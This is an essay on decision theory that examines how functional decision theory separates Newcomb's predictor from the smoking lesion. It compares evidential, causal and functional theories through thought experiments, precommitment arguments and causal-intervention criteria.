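# Functional decision theory's line between lesions and predictors

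## Two problems with the same probabilities

Functional decision theory (FDT) is a theory of rational choice that Yudkowsky and Soares proposed in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) as an alternative to evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT). Adherents of EDT and CDT have disagreed for decades about what an agent should do when her act is a sign of something it cannot cause. A functional decision theorist treats her choice as the output of her decision function, a fixed mathematical function that takes her beliefs, goals and observations and returns an act. She asks which output of that function would yield the best outcome.

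Much of the argument for FDT relies on two thought experiments, Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion problem. In Newcomb's problem, someone has forecast the agent's choice, and the FDT agent reasons as if the forecast depends on what she now decides. In the smoking lesion problem, a disease is just as strongly correlated with the agent's choice, but she reasons as if her decision has no bearing on the disease. The dispute is over what distinguishes the forecast from the disease, and whether anyone has stated the distinction exactly.

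### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised Newcomb's problem, and Nozick introduced it to philosophers in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor whose past forecasts of this kind were right 99% of the time put the million in box B if and only if she forecast that the agent would leave box A behind. The predictor has now gone. The agent can take only box B (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). The dollar amounts stand for utility, meaning how much the agent values each outcome.

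EDT, CDT and FDT are all theories of expected utility. To evaluate an act, the agent multiplies the worth of each possible outcome by the probability of that outcome if she performs the act, and adds up the results:

EU(act) = Σ P(outcome if act) × U(outcome)

The words "if act" matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who decides not to study because he thinks the effort is wasted whether he is going to pass or fail. He ignores that studying raises his chance of passing. All three theories make the probabilities depend on the act, but they differ over how.

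In EDT the dependence is evidential. The probability of an outcome "if act" is its probability given that the agent has performed the act, so she picks the act she would be happiest to learn she had performed. In CDT the dependence is causal. The agent supposes that she performs the act, lets everything the act causes change, and holds the rest of the world fixed. In FDT the agent supposes that her decision function returns a certain output, and lets everything change that would differ if the output differed, whether or not her act causes it. Yudkowsky and Soares call this subjunctive dependence.

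Take the EDT agent first. If she one-boxes, the predictor has very probably forecast it, so box B is full with probability 0.99. If she two-boxes, box B is full with probability only 0.01. Her sums are:

- one-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

The EDT agent one-boxes. (Yudkowsky and Soares mistakenly give the expected value of one-boxing as $999,000 when they discuss EDT, but they give the correct $990,000 when they calculate it for the FDT agent from the same figures.) With these stakes, the predictor only needs to be right more than 50.05% of the time, not 99%, for one-boxing to have the higher expected value. The agent must also be uncertain about what she will do, because she cannot condition on an event to which she gives probability zero. If she is already sure that she will two-box, she cannot evaluate one-boxing.

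The CDT agent reasons that the predictor has already acted, so nothing she does now can change the probability p that she assigns to box B being full. One-boxing is therefore worth p × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000, which is $1,000 more whatever the value of p. This is an argument from dominance, meaning that one act is better than another in every state of the world that the agent cannot affect. The CDT agent therefore takes both boxes, the predictor foresees this, and she typically gets $1,000.

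Causal decision theorists know that one-boxers end up richer. David Lewis replied in *Why Ain'cha Rich* that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because there was no million in the box by the time they chose. He quoted Allan Gibbard and William Harper's moral that if a good predictor rewards predicted irrationality, then "irrationality will be richly rewarded".

The FDT agent one-boxes. She calculates the same expected payoffs as the EDT agent, $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, but for a different reason. She thinks the predictor has an accurate model of how she decides. So when she imagines her decision function returning "take both", she must also imagine the predictor's model returning "take both" and the box being empty. She does not believe that her act sends any signal back in time.

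### The smoking lesion problem

The other problem has the same stakes. In an imaginary world, smoking does not cause lung cancer, but smokers get it far more often than non-smokers because an arterial lesion causes both a love of smoking and the disease. Of people with the lesion, 99% develop lung cancer, which is always fatal. Of people without it, 1% do. The agent can neither observe nor control whether she has the lesion. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000. Yudkowsky and Soares credit this case to the philosopher Brian Skyrms, who published it in 1980.

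Theorists introduced cases of this type partly because Newcomb's problem divides people so much. *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)* reports that some have argued intuitions are clearer in these more realistic "medical" versions. Most people who accept the description of the case think the agent may as well smoke, since abstaining does not protect her.

Smoking really does cause cancer, which readers may find hard to forget when considering the smoking example. For that reason, Yudkowsky (2010) used chewing gum in *Timeless Decision Theory*, an earlier proposal of his. In his example, 90% of gum-chewers die of throat abscesses before the age of 50, compared with 10% of other people. A gene causes both the chewing and the abscesses, and the gum itself gives some protection. Among carriers of the gene, 89% of chewers die, compared with 99% of abstainers. Among non-carriers, the figures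 are 8% and 11%. Chewing is therefore evidence that one has the gene, but it improves one's chances of survival whether or not one has it.

An EDT agent doesn't smoke, because learning that she smoked would make it much more likely that she has the lesion and the cancer. A CDT agent smokes. Smoking has no effect on the cancer, so she gives cancer the same probability either way and takes the extra $1,000. An FDT agent also smokes. She gives cancer the same probability whether she imagines smoking or abstaining, because in her view the disease doesn't depend on any model of how she decides.

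| | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion problem |
|---|---|---|
| EDT agent | one-boxes | refrains |
| CDT agent | two-boxes | smokes |
| FDT agent | one-boxes | smokes |

### Renaming the variables

The verdicts in the EDT and CDT rows are not independent of each other. Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, distinguished value, which measures how welcome the news of an act would be, from utility, which measures how well the act promotes the agent's goals. An EDT agent maximises value and a CDT agent maximises utility. In their biblical example, the two aims call for different acts. King Solomon wants to send for another man's wife. He knows that uncharismatic rulers often do such things and often face revolts, but also that their ignoble bearing causes the revolts, not the wife-taking. Gibbard and Harper remarked, in a sentence that Yudkowsky quotes,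 that Newcomb's problem "has the same structure as the case of Solomon".

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this point, which they credit to Gibbard and Harper, by writing out a probability model of Newcomb's problem and then changing only its labels. In the model, an agent's act corresponds to a predisposition to one-box or two-box. The predisposition determines the forecast, except in the 1% of cases where the predictor errs, and the forecast determines the contents of box B.

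| In Newcomb's problem | In the smoking lesion problem |
|---|---|
| Predisposition: one-boxer or two-boxer | Lesion: absent or present |
| Predictor right (99%) or wrong (1%) | Disease follows the usual pattern (99%) or does not (1%) |
| Prediction: one-boxing or two-boxing | Cancer: no or yes |
| Box B: full or empty | Agent: alive or dead |
| Act: take one box or take both | Act: refrain or smoke |

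The probabilities and payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem. A smoker has the lesion and so a 99% chance of cancer, which makes smoking worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000, or $11,000, the same as two-boxing. Refraining is worth $990,000. An EDT agent decides using only the probabilities and payoffs, so if she one-boxes, she must also refrain from smoking.

The model makes smoking a perfect sign of the lesion, which the story does not say, but this matters little. With a 99% cancer rate among carriers and 1% among everyone else, the EDT agent refrains as long as smoking raises her probability of having the lesion by a little over a tenth of a percentage point. The forum post *Counterfactuals* instead makes every link perfect, so anyone who smokes or two-boxes is certain to get the small gain together with the big loss. The two problems are then completely alike in their evidence.

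Besides the probabilities, a CDT agent needs to know only what causes what, and that is also the same under the new labels. Her act causes neither the prediction nor the cancer. In both problems, something in the background has already determined whether she gets the million, and she decides only whether to take a sure thousand. So if she two-boxes, she must also smoke.

According to Yudkowsky and Soares, Gibbard and Harper concluded that a rational agent cannot consistently both one-box and smoke. She can two-box and smoke, as a CDT agent does, or one-box and refrain, as an EDT agent does. If she one-boxes because it is good evidence of a million, she has equally good evidence in favour of refraining. If she smokes because smoking does not affect whether she gets cancer, she has to admit that taking the second box does not change whether the million is there. Causal decision theorists use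 the analogy to argue that one-boxing must be irrational, because it is the same mistake as refraining from smoking, which is plainly irrational.

Yudkowsky and Soares think this a fair criticism of someone who one-boxes and refrains, but they deny that the choice is between these two pairings. The agent who does best on average over both problems one-boxes and smokes, and they claim that FDT yields this third pairing from a single rule. The claim depends on the single rule because, as they acknowledge, a person could also outdo both older theories by switching judiciously between EDT and CDT. They therefore need to show that the FDT agent is doing something other than switching. The renaming argument succeeds if only probabilities, payoffs and causes bear on a choice, and they reject that premise. They think it also matters what depends on the agent's decision function, and renaming does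 not preserve those dependencies.

Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge an objection to the smoking lesion that the philosopher Ellery Eells made in 1984, which is that the agent has to choose without knowing her own desires. If she can notice that she longs for a cigarette, she already has the evidence that smoking would give her, so an EDT agent can smoke. This argument is known as the "tickle defence". An EDT agent can also smoke if she accepts Richard Jeffrey's ratification rule, under which an agent should choose only an act that she would still prefer on the supposition that she had settled on it. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that the case is contrived, and add that the statistics mislead the EDT agent. If everyone around her followed EDT, nobody would smoke, and smoking could not correlate with the lesion. For the correlation to hold, she has to live among people who decide differently from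 her, and not know it. They call the problem "badly confused", say they discuss it only for its historical significance, and recommend that philosophers abandon it.

So the smoking lesion is weak evidence against EDT. This doesn't undermine Gibbard and Harper's pairing, because the defences that let an EDT agent smoke also lead her to two-box. A theorist who wants to one-box and smoke still has to find a difference between the predictor and the lesion.

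### What a principled line would need

Nozick asked for such a difference at the outset. He thought one should take both boxes but did not think he had shown it. In a passage Yudkowsky quotes, he asked one-boxers what justifies following dominance in the cases with a common cause but abandoning it in Newcomb's problem. He was also wary of his own side's use of the analogy. Even if a one-boxer cannot name any difference, anyone pressing the analogy still has to explain why one case seems clear and the other does not. According to Yudkowsky, most two-boxers answer that the seeming difference is a psychological illusion.

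To answer Nozick, a theorist must at least be able to state the difference between the predictor and the lesion without mentioning the verdicts she wants. If she defined a predictor-like thing as anything an agent ought to treat as varying with the agent's choice, and a lesion-like thing as anything else, then one-boxing and smoking would both follow, but only because she had written them into the definition. A causal decision theorist could use the same definitions to classify the predictor and the lesion together.

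The line also has to sort cases that weren't used to draw it. Newcomb's predictor is a person who reasons about the agent and acts on the result, while the lesion is a defect in an artery. Any of these differences would separate the two cases, but they give conflicting answers for, say, a forecaster who goes entirely by a gene and never considers how the agent reasons. A theorist with an exact line can say what to do in that case before consulting her intuitions about it. If she has to consult them first, her intuitions, rather than the line, are sorting the cases.

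Finally, the functional decision theorist must explain why the difference between lesions and predictors should matter to choice. A difference can be exact and make no mention of verdicts, yet still be irrelevant. For example, the rule "Treat the hidden fact as varying with your choice when the stake is money, and not when it is your health" would give one-boxing and smoking, and would sort any new case in which the stake is one or the other. Nobody would follow it, since there is no reason why the kind of stake should have this effect. FDT's difference is much more plausible, but a causal decision theorist will still ask why it should matter. On her view, an agent should care about what her act causes, and the act causes neither the forecast nor the lesion. The functional decision theorist has to give her a reason to count a dependence that does not run from the act to its effects.

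## Subjunctive dependence, the proposed difference

Yudkowsky and Soares think Newcomb's predictor differs from a lesion in that it builds an accurate model of the agent and reasons about how she will behave. If the predictor is reliable, they argue, its forecast depends in a sense on what the agent will later do. They deny that the lesion's tendency to cause cancer depends in this sense on whether the agent smokes.

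This leaves them to explain what subjunctive dependence is, and the easiest way into it is a case without a predictor.

### The psychological twin

In the psychological twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent and her twin sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate. Each has to cooperate or defect. Both know that they reason in the same way, from the same considerations. The agent's payoffs are:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
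|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

These are the payoffs of Newcomb's problem, with the twin's choice in place of the contents of box B. Lewis argued in 1979 that the two problems have the same structure. A CDT agent defects because of the same dominance argument that leads her to two-box. The twin reasons the same way, so each leaves with $1,000.

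An FDT agent reasons that she and her twin are following a single decision process, which will reach the same conclusion for both of them. She gets $1,000,000 if they both cooperate and $1,000 if they both defect, so she cooperates. She asks what would happen if the process they share reached a different conclusion. She doesn't ask what would happen if she decided by some other process, because then the twin might keep using the old one and choose differently.

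An EDT agent also cooperates, since learning that she had cooperated would be good news. The case therefore can't show that the FDT agent is tracking anything beyond evidence. It is useful because the reason the choices match is plain. The same way of reasoning produces both, without anyone forecasting anything.

Philosophers had made similar arguments before FDT. Leslie (1991) imagined an exact double of himself in the other half of the universe. If he wanted a bird killed over there, he only had to throw a stone at a bird over here, because his double would do the same. He called this "quasi-causing" the double's throw, which he thought was not true causation but was just as good for guaranteeing that things get done. Drescher (2006), in *Good and Real*, defended cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. A player cannot cause the other to cooperate, but her cooperating can entail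 that the other does, because if defecting is right for her, it is right for the other player too. Leslie's argument requires a perfect physical copy, whereas Drescher's requires only that the same reasons apply to both players. FDT's requirement falls between these, since the twins must compute the same function but can differ in every other way.

### Calculators, a scribe and a coincidence

Yudkowsky had already made the point with calculators in 2010. He imagined one in Mongolia and another on Neptune, both multiplying 678 by 987, and represented the output of the abstract computation as a single node on which both displays depend. Someone who knows exactly how the two machines work, but hasn't done the multiplication, can find out what one will display by looking at the other. His forum post *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* summarises his theory in one sentence, in which an agent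 chooses as though she controlled the output of the computation she implements, including "all other instantiations and simulations of that computation". The conference paper *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) describes FDT as the successor to this theory and as a generalisation of the "updateless decision theory" that Wei Dai proposed in 2009.

In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, two calculators on opposite sides of the globe are adding 6288 and 1048. They may differ in design, but if both work properly, both will display 7336. When two physical systems compute the same function, Yudkowsky and Soares say that the behaviour of each "subjunctively depends" on that function. By this definition, each calculator depends on the function rather than on the other calculator. They add in a footnote that they refer to the function only to simplify the exposition and take no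 view on whether such mathematical objects exist.

The calculators also help explain why the predictor can be fallible. A cosmic ray might change one calculator's answer, so a person who reads 7336 on one display can be fairly sure, but not certain, that the other shows the same. Similarly, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an imperfect model weakens the link between the predictor's forecast and the choice but doesn't remove it.

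Computing the same function is different from having a common cause. Two calculators on Earth owe their existence to many of the same events, but Yudkowsky and Soares point out that humans and aliens could have discovered arithmetic independently and built calculators on different sides of the universe. Those calculators would agree without any shared history to explain why. The example doesn't show, however, that the correlation in Newcomb's problem lacks a common cause. The predictor presumably learned about the agent by observing her or people like her, so the agent's earlier character influenced both the forecast and the choice, much as the lesion influences both the cancer and the smoking. The functional decision theorist has to say that the forecast also depends on the function, and that this dependence is what should matter to the agent.

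Yudkowsky and Soares then imagine a scribe in Paris who waits to write down whatever a calculator displays. What she writes depends causally on the calculator's output. They say it also depends subjunctively on that output, because she would have written a different number if the calculator had displayed one. They conclude that causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. An FDT agent needs this to be true, because she has to take account of the ordinary effects of her act as well as the forecast. For example, if she takes both boxes, she gets the $1,000 in box A because she reached for it.

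However, the scribe doesn't fit the definition. She isn't computing a sum, and she may not know how to add. Her notes depend on the calculator only in that they would have been different if its output had been. Yudkowsky and Soares are therefore using two criteria, one about computing the same function and the other about what would have differed. The second is broader. It covers the scribe, and it also covers the two calculators if one can make sense of supposing that 6288 + 1048 had come to something other than 7336. That supposition is a counterpossible, or mathematically impossible, and Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that nobody has a satisfactory theory of how to reason from such suppositions.

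For contrast, they suppose that the Parisian calculator and one in Tokyo are both pink by coincidence. Had the scribe chosen green for hers, that would have made no difference to the colour of the Tokyo calculator, so neither colour depends on the other.

A lesion's link to smoking isn't a coincidence, though, because the lesion causes people to love smoking. A closer parallel would be a factory that painted both calculators from the same tin. The match then has an explanation, and a person who sees one calculator learns something about the other. But if the scribe had bought a green calculator, the Tokyo one would have stayed pink, so Yudkowsky and Soares's point still holds. When they call the correlation between smoking and cancer "merely statistical", they mean that the cancer would have been the same if the agent had decided differently, not that the correlation has no explanation.

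### All and only

In Yudkowsky and Soares's view, an agent who imagines choosing differently must imagine changes in "all and only those things" that subjunctively depend on her decision function's output. A CDT agent violates the "all" by holding the forecast fixed when she imagines two-boxing, and an EDT agent violates the "only" by letting the probability of cancer change when she imagines smoking.

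Both halves of the requirement matter in a blackmail case that Yudkowsky and Soares take from an earlier paper by Soares and Fallenstein. An agent hears a rumour that termites have infested her house, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts whether she would pay $1,000 if she received a certain letter. The predictor sends the letter only if there are no termites and she would pay, or there are termites and she would refuse. The agent receives the letter, which explains all this, and has to decide whether to pay.

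An EDT agent who gets the letter pays, because paying then means that she has no termites. The predictor decides whether to send the letter by forecasting the agent, so an FDT agent treats the sending of the letter as depending on her decision. She holds the termites fixed, because they are in the house or not whatever she decides. If her function returns "pay", she gets the letter when the house is sound and loses $1,000. If it returns "refuse", she gets the letter when the house has termites, which would have been there anyway. Paying only changes the circumstances in which the letter arrives, so she refuses.

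A CDT agent also refuses to pay. Unlike the smoking lesion problem, this case doesn't require the agent to be ignorant of her own desires, so it is better evidence that an EDT agent attends to too many correlations. But it is easy here to tell that the letter depends on the agent's decision function and the termites don't, because the story states that the predictor bases the letter on a forecast and has no influence over the termites. Yudkowsky and Soares explicitly set aside how an agent would work out what depends on her function in general, so their requirement is only as exact as their account of that dependence.

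### Sharing a function, modelling it, and matching it

By Yudkowsky and Soares's definition, a predictor's forecast would depend on the agent's decision function because the predictor computes that same function. But they write that the predictor is "not literally implementing the same decision function as the agent" and instead has an accurate mental representation of it, a "twin" of the agent inside her mind. In the next paragraph they use a weaker description, in which the predictor's decision, like the twin's, "reliably corresponds to the agent's decision". They treat these descriptions as equivalent, but each can be true in a case where another is false.

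Two systems can compute the same function without either representing the other. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine humans and aliens independently adopting the same decision theory. If a human and an alien then face the same problem with the same beliefs and goals, they compute the same function, even though neither has a model of the other or knows that the other exists.

A predictor can also represent the agent's function accurately without computing it. For example, a mathematician could read a complete description of the agent's decision procedure and prove, from one general feature of it, that any procedure of this kind takes one box, without working through the procedure step by step. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for something like this, since they say the representation could be a mental model, a computer simulation or notes on scratch paper. They also require the predictor to use her representation.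 A clerk who kept the same description in a drawer and filled box B by tossing a coin would have an accurate representation, but her coin tosses wouldn't depend on the agent.

Finally, one thing can reliably match another without sharing or modelling anything, as the cancer does in the smoking lesion problem. In Yudkowsky and Soares's renamed model, the cancer matches the agent's act exactly as often as the forecast does. If reliable correspondence were enough for subjunctive dependence, the cancer would depend on the agent's decision, and an FDT agent would have to refrain from smoking. Yudkowsky and Soares plainly don't intend this, since they say that the cancer is "not evaluating the agent's future decisions". But they are then using modelling again, not reliability, to separate the cancer from the forecast.

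One can reconcile the first two descriptions by distinguishing the predictor from a part of her. The predictor as a whole computes what to put in box B, which the agent doesn't compute. While doing so, she may run a model that computes the agent's function, and that model would be an instance of that function, meaning a physical system that counts as computing it. Soares suggests something similar in *Notes on can you control the past*, where he imagines a predictor called Omicron, who cannot work out what a person will draw but easily works out whether that person will one-box. Omicron could have contained the person's decision procedure, as applied to one simple problem, without ever containing the whole person with all her memories.

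This reading fits a predictor who runs a simulation, but it fits the mathematician less well because she reasons about the agent's function without running it. A functional decision theorist could say that proving what a function returns is a way of computing it, but then "computing the same function" covers much more than two calculators doing the same sum.

### Levinstein and Soares's version

The journal version of *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) defines subjunctive dependence as a relation between implementations of the same mathematical function. An FDT agent assumes that, for logical rather than causal reasons, these implementations give identical results even in scenarios she only imagines.

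They explain the disagreement between the theories by saying that an EDT agent treats spurious correlations as relevant to her choice, while a CDT agent treats relevant correlations as spurious. They argue that the correlation between the agent's choice and her twin's is not spurious, because the agent is free to cooperate or defect and so controls what her algorithm returns. Since her twin runs the same algorithm, they conclude that she also controls what her twin's algorithm returns.

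A causal decision theorist can accept the first two steps and still reject the conclusion. She can agree that two runs of one algorithm on the same input must give the same result, but say that the agent controls only the run in her own head. Yudkowsky and Soares describe this disagreement using Peirce's distinction between a type and its tokens. The word "the" printed twice is one type with two tokens. A CDT agent imagines changing a token, her own act, while an FDT agent imagines changing the type. They disagree about whether controlling one token means controlling the type. The shared algorithm guarantees that the tokens match, but it doesn't settle which of them an agent should hold fixed when she imagines acting differently.

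Levinstein and Soares support their answer with a case from the philosopher Arif Ahmed, which shows what happens to an agent who ignores the link. Death, who predicts people perfectly, tells an agent in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. He has already chosen whether to look for her in Damascus or in Aleppo. She can stay or travel for free, and she values survival at $1,000. For $1, she can buy a truly random coin to decide where she goes, and Death can't foresee how it will land. Without the coin she is certain to die, and with it she has an even chance of surviving.

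A CDT agent of the kind Levinstein and Soares consider declines the coin. She treats Death's location as independent of her choice, so at least one of the two cities always seems to offer her at least a 50% chance of survival, worth $500 or more. The coin is worth only $499 after its price. Refusing it seems very odd when she knows she will die otherwise. But an EDT agent also buys the coin, so the case is evidence that some non-causal correlations matter, but not that they matter because of shared functions. Levinstein and Soares also leave open that another version of CDT would recommend buying it.

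Proponents' account of predictors is looser than their definition of subjunctive dependence. In the 2017 conference paper, Soares and Levinstein say that good predictors use "the same or similar decision procedures" to those of the people they predict, and that Death runs a copy or near copy of the agent's procedure. In their anonymous-review manuscript of *Cheating Death in Damascus*, they say that Death need not run a copy and may just look up the agent's location in an appointment book. If he is reliable, his decision depends on the output of her algorithm "regardless of the means he employs". Yudkowsky and Soares's paper also gives Death an appointment book but, unlike the manuscript, specifies that someone wrote the entries by accurately predicting the agent's decision procedure.

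But in another case Levinstein and Soares do care how the forecast is made. Suppose that 99% of blue-eyed people two-box, that the agent has blue eyes, and that she knows the predictor goes only by eye colour. They say she will see no dependence between the forecast and her algorithm, and will take both boxes. This seems right, but if she knows her eye colour, an EDT agent would do the same, since her choice would tell her nothing more about the forecast. The example would separate subjunctive dependence from evidence only if she didn't know her eye colour, and then it would be much like the smoking lesion problem.

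The two remarks are consistent if "reliable" means that the predictor would have been right about this agent whatever her algorithm had returned. The appointment book is reliable in this sense, and the predictor who goes by eye colour is not. But this is the criterion from the scribe example, that the forecast would have differed if the output had, so a functional decision theorist can't use reliability to explain what subjunctive dependence is. Levinstein and Soares write in a note that an agent can partly read off such dependencies from her conditional probabilities. These probabilities don't distinguish the predictor from the lesion, because they stay the same when the variables are renamed.

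Levinstein and Soares's definition is clear about exact copies, which must give the same output on the same input. But most predictors at best approximate the people they predict, and Levinstein and Soares want the outputs to vary together in those cases too. That requires an account of when two different algorithms are similar enough, and they acknowledge that no full theory of this exists yet.

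## The precommitment test

In 2010, Yudkowsky separated the predictor from the lesion without mentioning functions, models or copies. He asked what a CDT agent would do if she could commit herself in advance. Yudkowsky and Soares use a version of his argument to show that an agent can consistently one-box and smoke. The argument is attractive because it relies almost entirely on judgements that causal decision theorists already accept.

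### Two binding offers

Yudkowsky and Soares imagine offering a CDT agent two commitments that she can't go back on. One makes her one-box in Newcomb's problem and takes effect before the predictor makes her forecast. The other makes her refrain in the smoking lesion problem and takes effect before the cancer spreads. They say that she would jump at the commitment to one-box and turn down the commitment to refrain, citing Burgess (2004), in *The Newcomb Problem*. The argument then runs as follows:

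1. Committing to one-box causes the predictor to expect one-boxing, and so causes her to fill box B. A CDT agent therefore wants to commit.
2. Committing to refrain from smoking doesn't change whether the agent has the lesion or gets cancer. A CDT agent therefore doesn't want to commit.
3. She judges both offers by the same rule, and the payoffs and probabilities are the same in both problems, so the problems must differ in some other way.
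4. This difference changes what she should do about the offers, so it matters to choice.

With the figures given earlier, a CDT agent expects $11,000 if she expects to two-box and $990,000 if she has committed to one-boxing, so she would pay up to $979,000 to make the commitment. But someone would have to pay her $1,000 to give up smoking, because she would lose the pleasure and be no safer.

Yudkowsky's "Newcomb's Soda" shows that timing isn't enough to explain this, even though the agent already has the lesion when she gets the offer about smoking and the predictor hasn't yet made her forecast. A subject in a trial is about to drink one of two sodas, assigned at random. The chocolate soda gives her an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, and the vanilla soda gives her one for vanilla. She can detect the desire only by seeing which ice cream she picks. Everyone who drinks the chocolate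 soda later receives $1,000,000, and everyone who eats vanilla ice cream receives $1,000. Of earlier subjects who ate chocolate ice cream, 90% had drunk the chocolate soda, and 90% of those who ate vanilla had drunk the vanilla soda.

Suppose she can commit to a flavour before anyone assigns her a soda. The assignment is still undecided, as the forecast is when an agent commits early in Newcomb's problem, but her commitment has no influence on it. A CDT agent commits to vanilla. So does an EDT agent, since an early commitment isn't evidence about a random assignment. Vanilla has an expected value of $501,000 and chocolate $500,000. If the EDT agent waits until she has drunk the soda, she prefers chocolate, which is then worth $900,000 to her, against $101,000 for vanilla. The two theories disagree about what to choose in the moment, but both recommend committing early to vanilla here and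 to one-boxing in Newcomb's problem.

### From the offers to the boxes

A causal decision theorist can accept all of this and still two-box. She has to admit that Newcomb's problem differs from the smoking lesion problem, but she can say that the difference matters only when she is deciding whether to commit before the prediction, not when she is choosing boxes afterward. If someone offered her the commitment to one-box after the predictor had left, she would turn it down.

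Burgess (2012), in *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, compares Newcomb's problem with Kavka's toxin puzzle. In that puzzle, a scientist will pay someone $10,000 if, by midnight, he intends to drink a toxin the next day. The toxin would make him ill for a few hours, but he doesn't have to drink it to get the money. Burgess concludes from both cases that a person can have a reason to intend something without having a reason to do it. Yudkowsky and Soares cite him for the two offers, but a two-boxer could use this later paper to resist their conclusion.

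Yudkowsky had tried to close this gap by arguing that a CDT agent is inconsistent over time. Before the forecast she wants to one-box, but after it she wants to two-box, so she needs a way to bind herself in advance, as Ulysses did at the mast. Yudkowsky anticipated the reply that Ulysses expected his preferences to change, whereas the CDT agent always prefers more money to less. She commits in order to influence the predictor, which a later decision can't do.

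Yudkowsky's answer was that people who decide at the last moment to one-box get the same million as people who committed beforehand. He compared the CDT agent's excuse with that of an EDT agent who wants to commit to vanilla, then eats chocolate, and says that her decision carries different news at different times. If this is a bad excuse because the payoff is the same whenever she decides, he argued, then so is the CDT agent's. But a causal decision theorist has a reason to treat the two excuses differently, since she thinks that effects matter to choice and news doesn't. Yudkowsky acknowledged that he hadn't yet argued for judging consistency by outcomes alone, and at that point claimed only to have shown that the problems have different structures.

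In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) argues against defenders of the standard theories, but the two-boxer can use his objection as another reply. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne had suggested that a bad result doesn't count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. Meacham objects that a problem in which the agent can bind herself is a different problem, so what happens there doesn't excuse what happens in the original. By the same reasoning, what a CDT agent would sign beforehand doesn't settle what she should do if nobody offered her anything to sign.

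However, Meacham also proposes a rule that makes such offers unnecessary. In his "cohesive decision theory", an agent performs the act that belongs to the best overall strategy, where a strategy gives an act for every decision problem she might face. She rates strategies by her initial probabilities, not the ones she has at the time of choice:

CoEU(strategy) = Σ P_initial(outcome if strategy) × U_initial(outcome)

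In effect, the agent does what she would have bound herself to do. Like ordinary expected utility, this rule has a causal and an evidential version, depending on how one reads "if". The causal version recommends smoking, and it recommends one-boxing when following that strategy causes a favourable forecast, so one rule gives both of FDT's verdicts without mentioning functions. One problem, which Meacham notes, is that rules of this kind would send an alcoholic to a bar where she expects to get drunk, because the best strategy is to go and not drink.

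### The line as a causal criterion

The two offers reveal a difference in causal position. The forecast lies downstream of the agent's disposition to choose, and the cancer doesn't. One can state this exactly by imagining an intervention that sets her disposition by hand and lets only its effects change. Using "do" for such an intervention, the probabilities in Newcomb's problem are:

- P(box B full | do(disposed to one-box)) = 0.99
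- P(box B full | do(disposed to two-box)) = 0.01

In the smoking lesion problem, if half of the population has the lesion, they are:

- P(cancer | do(disposed to smoke)) = 0.5
- P(cancer | do(disposed to refrain)) = 0.5

On this criterion, an agent should treat a hidden fact as varying with her choice if intervening at some time on what she is disposed to choose would change the probability of that fact. This also explains why renaming the variables made the two problems look identical. The renamed model puts the lesion in the place of the predisposition to one-box or two-box. But the lesion causes a predisposition, the love of smoking, rather than being one, and it causes cancer by a separate route. Changing what a person is disposed to choose would not change whether she has the lesion.

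The criterion doesn't refer to verdicts or functions, and a causal decision theorist already has the concepts to apply it. Burgess had also analysed Newcomb's problem as a kind of common-cause problem. But what the agent should do depends on whether the common cause is her own disposition or something that causes that disposition, and Spohn (2012) builds his account on this distinction in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*.

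Spohn had been a two-boxer since 1976, but he later came to think that causal decision theorists should one-box. He separates an agent's act from her decision, by which he means the whole state of beliefs, desires and intentions that produces the act. Eells had assumed that some unknown factor causes both the forecast and this state. On that assumption, the tickle defence leads an agent who knows her own state to two-box. Spohn suggests that the decision itself causes both the forecast and the act. If so, the agent should decide to one-box, because that decision brings about the million, and then carry it out.

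Spohn applies the same distinction to smoking. If a gene causes both lung cancer and the desire to smoke, a person with the desire may as well smoke. If the desire itself causes cancer by some route other than smoking, he thinks she should neither have the desire nor smoke. This second verdict goes beyond the precommitment argument. A contract to refrain would stop her from smoking but leave her with the desire, so a CDT agent would refuse to sign it. FDT seems to agree with the CDT agent, because goals are among the inputs to a decision function, and imagining a different output doesn't change the inputs. The criterion matches the two offers only if the intervention changes what she is disposed to choose and not what she wants.

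Spohn acknowledges a weak point in his account. The agent in Newcomb's problem may hear about the boxes only after the predictor has left, so it is hard to see how her decision could have caused the forecast. He suggests that she was committed to one-boxing all along, simply by being rational, and discovers this when she deliberates. He compares this to the way a person may believe there are no ice bears in Africa without ever having considered the question. His suggestion is plausible for some agents, but if an agent finds that she was committed to two-boxing, his account gives her no way to have been committed to anything else. Hoefer, Viger and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, also defend one-boxing by appeal to a common cause, but they treat a decision as a process extended over time. They compare it to a golf swing, which needs a follow-through after the ball has gone, and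 argue that a rational person's choice has to cohere with the earlier states of mind that the predictor relied on.

### Genes and habits

In a forum post, *Two-boxing, smoking and chewing gum in Medical Newcomb problems*, Caspar Oesterheld imagines a study showing that most people who two-box have a certain gene, which one-boxers lack. A predictor called Omega looks only at the agent's DNA and puts $1,000,000 in box B if she lacks the gene and nothing if she has it. *Did EDT get it right all along?*, a post that adapts the case, describes it as an attempt to turn Newcomb's problem into a medical one while keeping the intuition that one should one-box.

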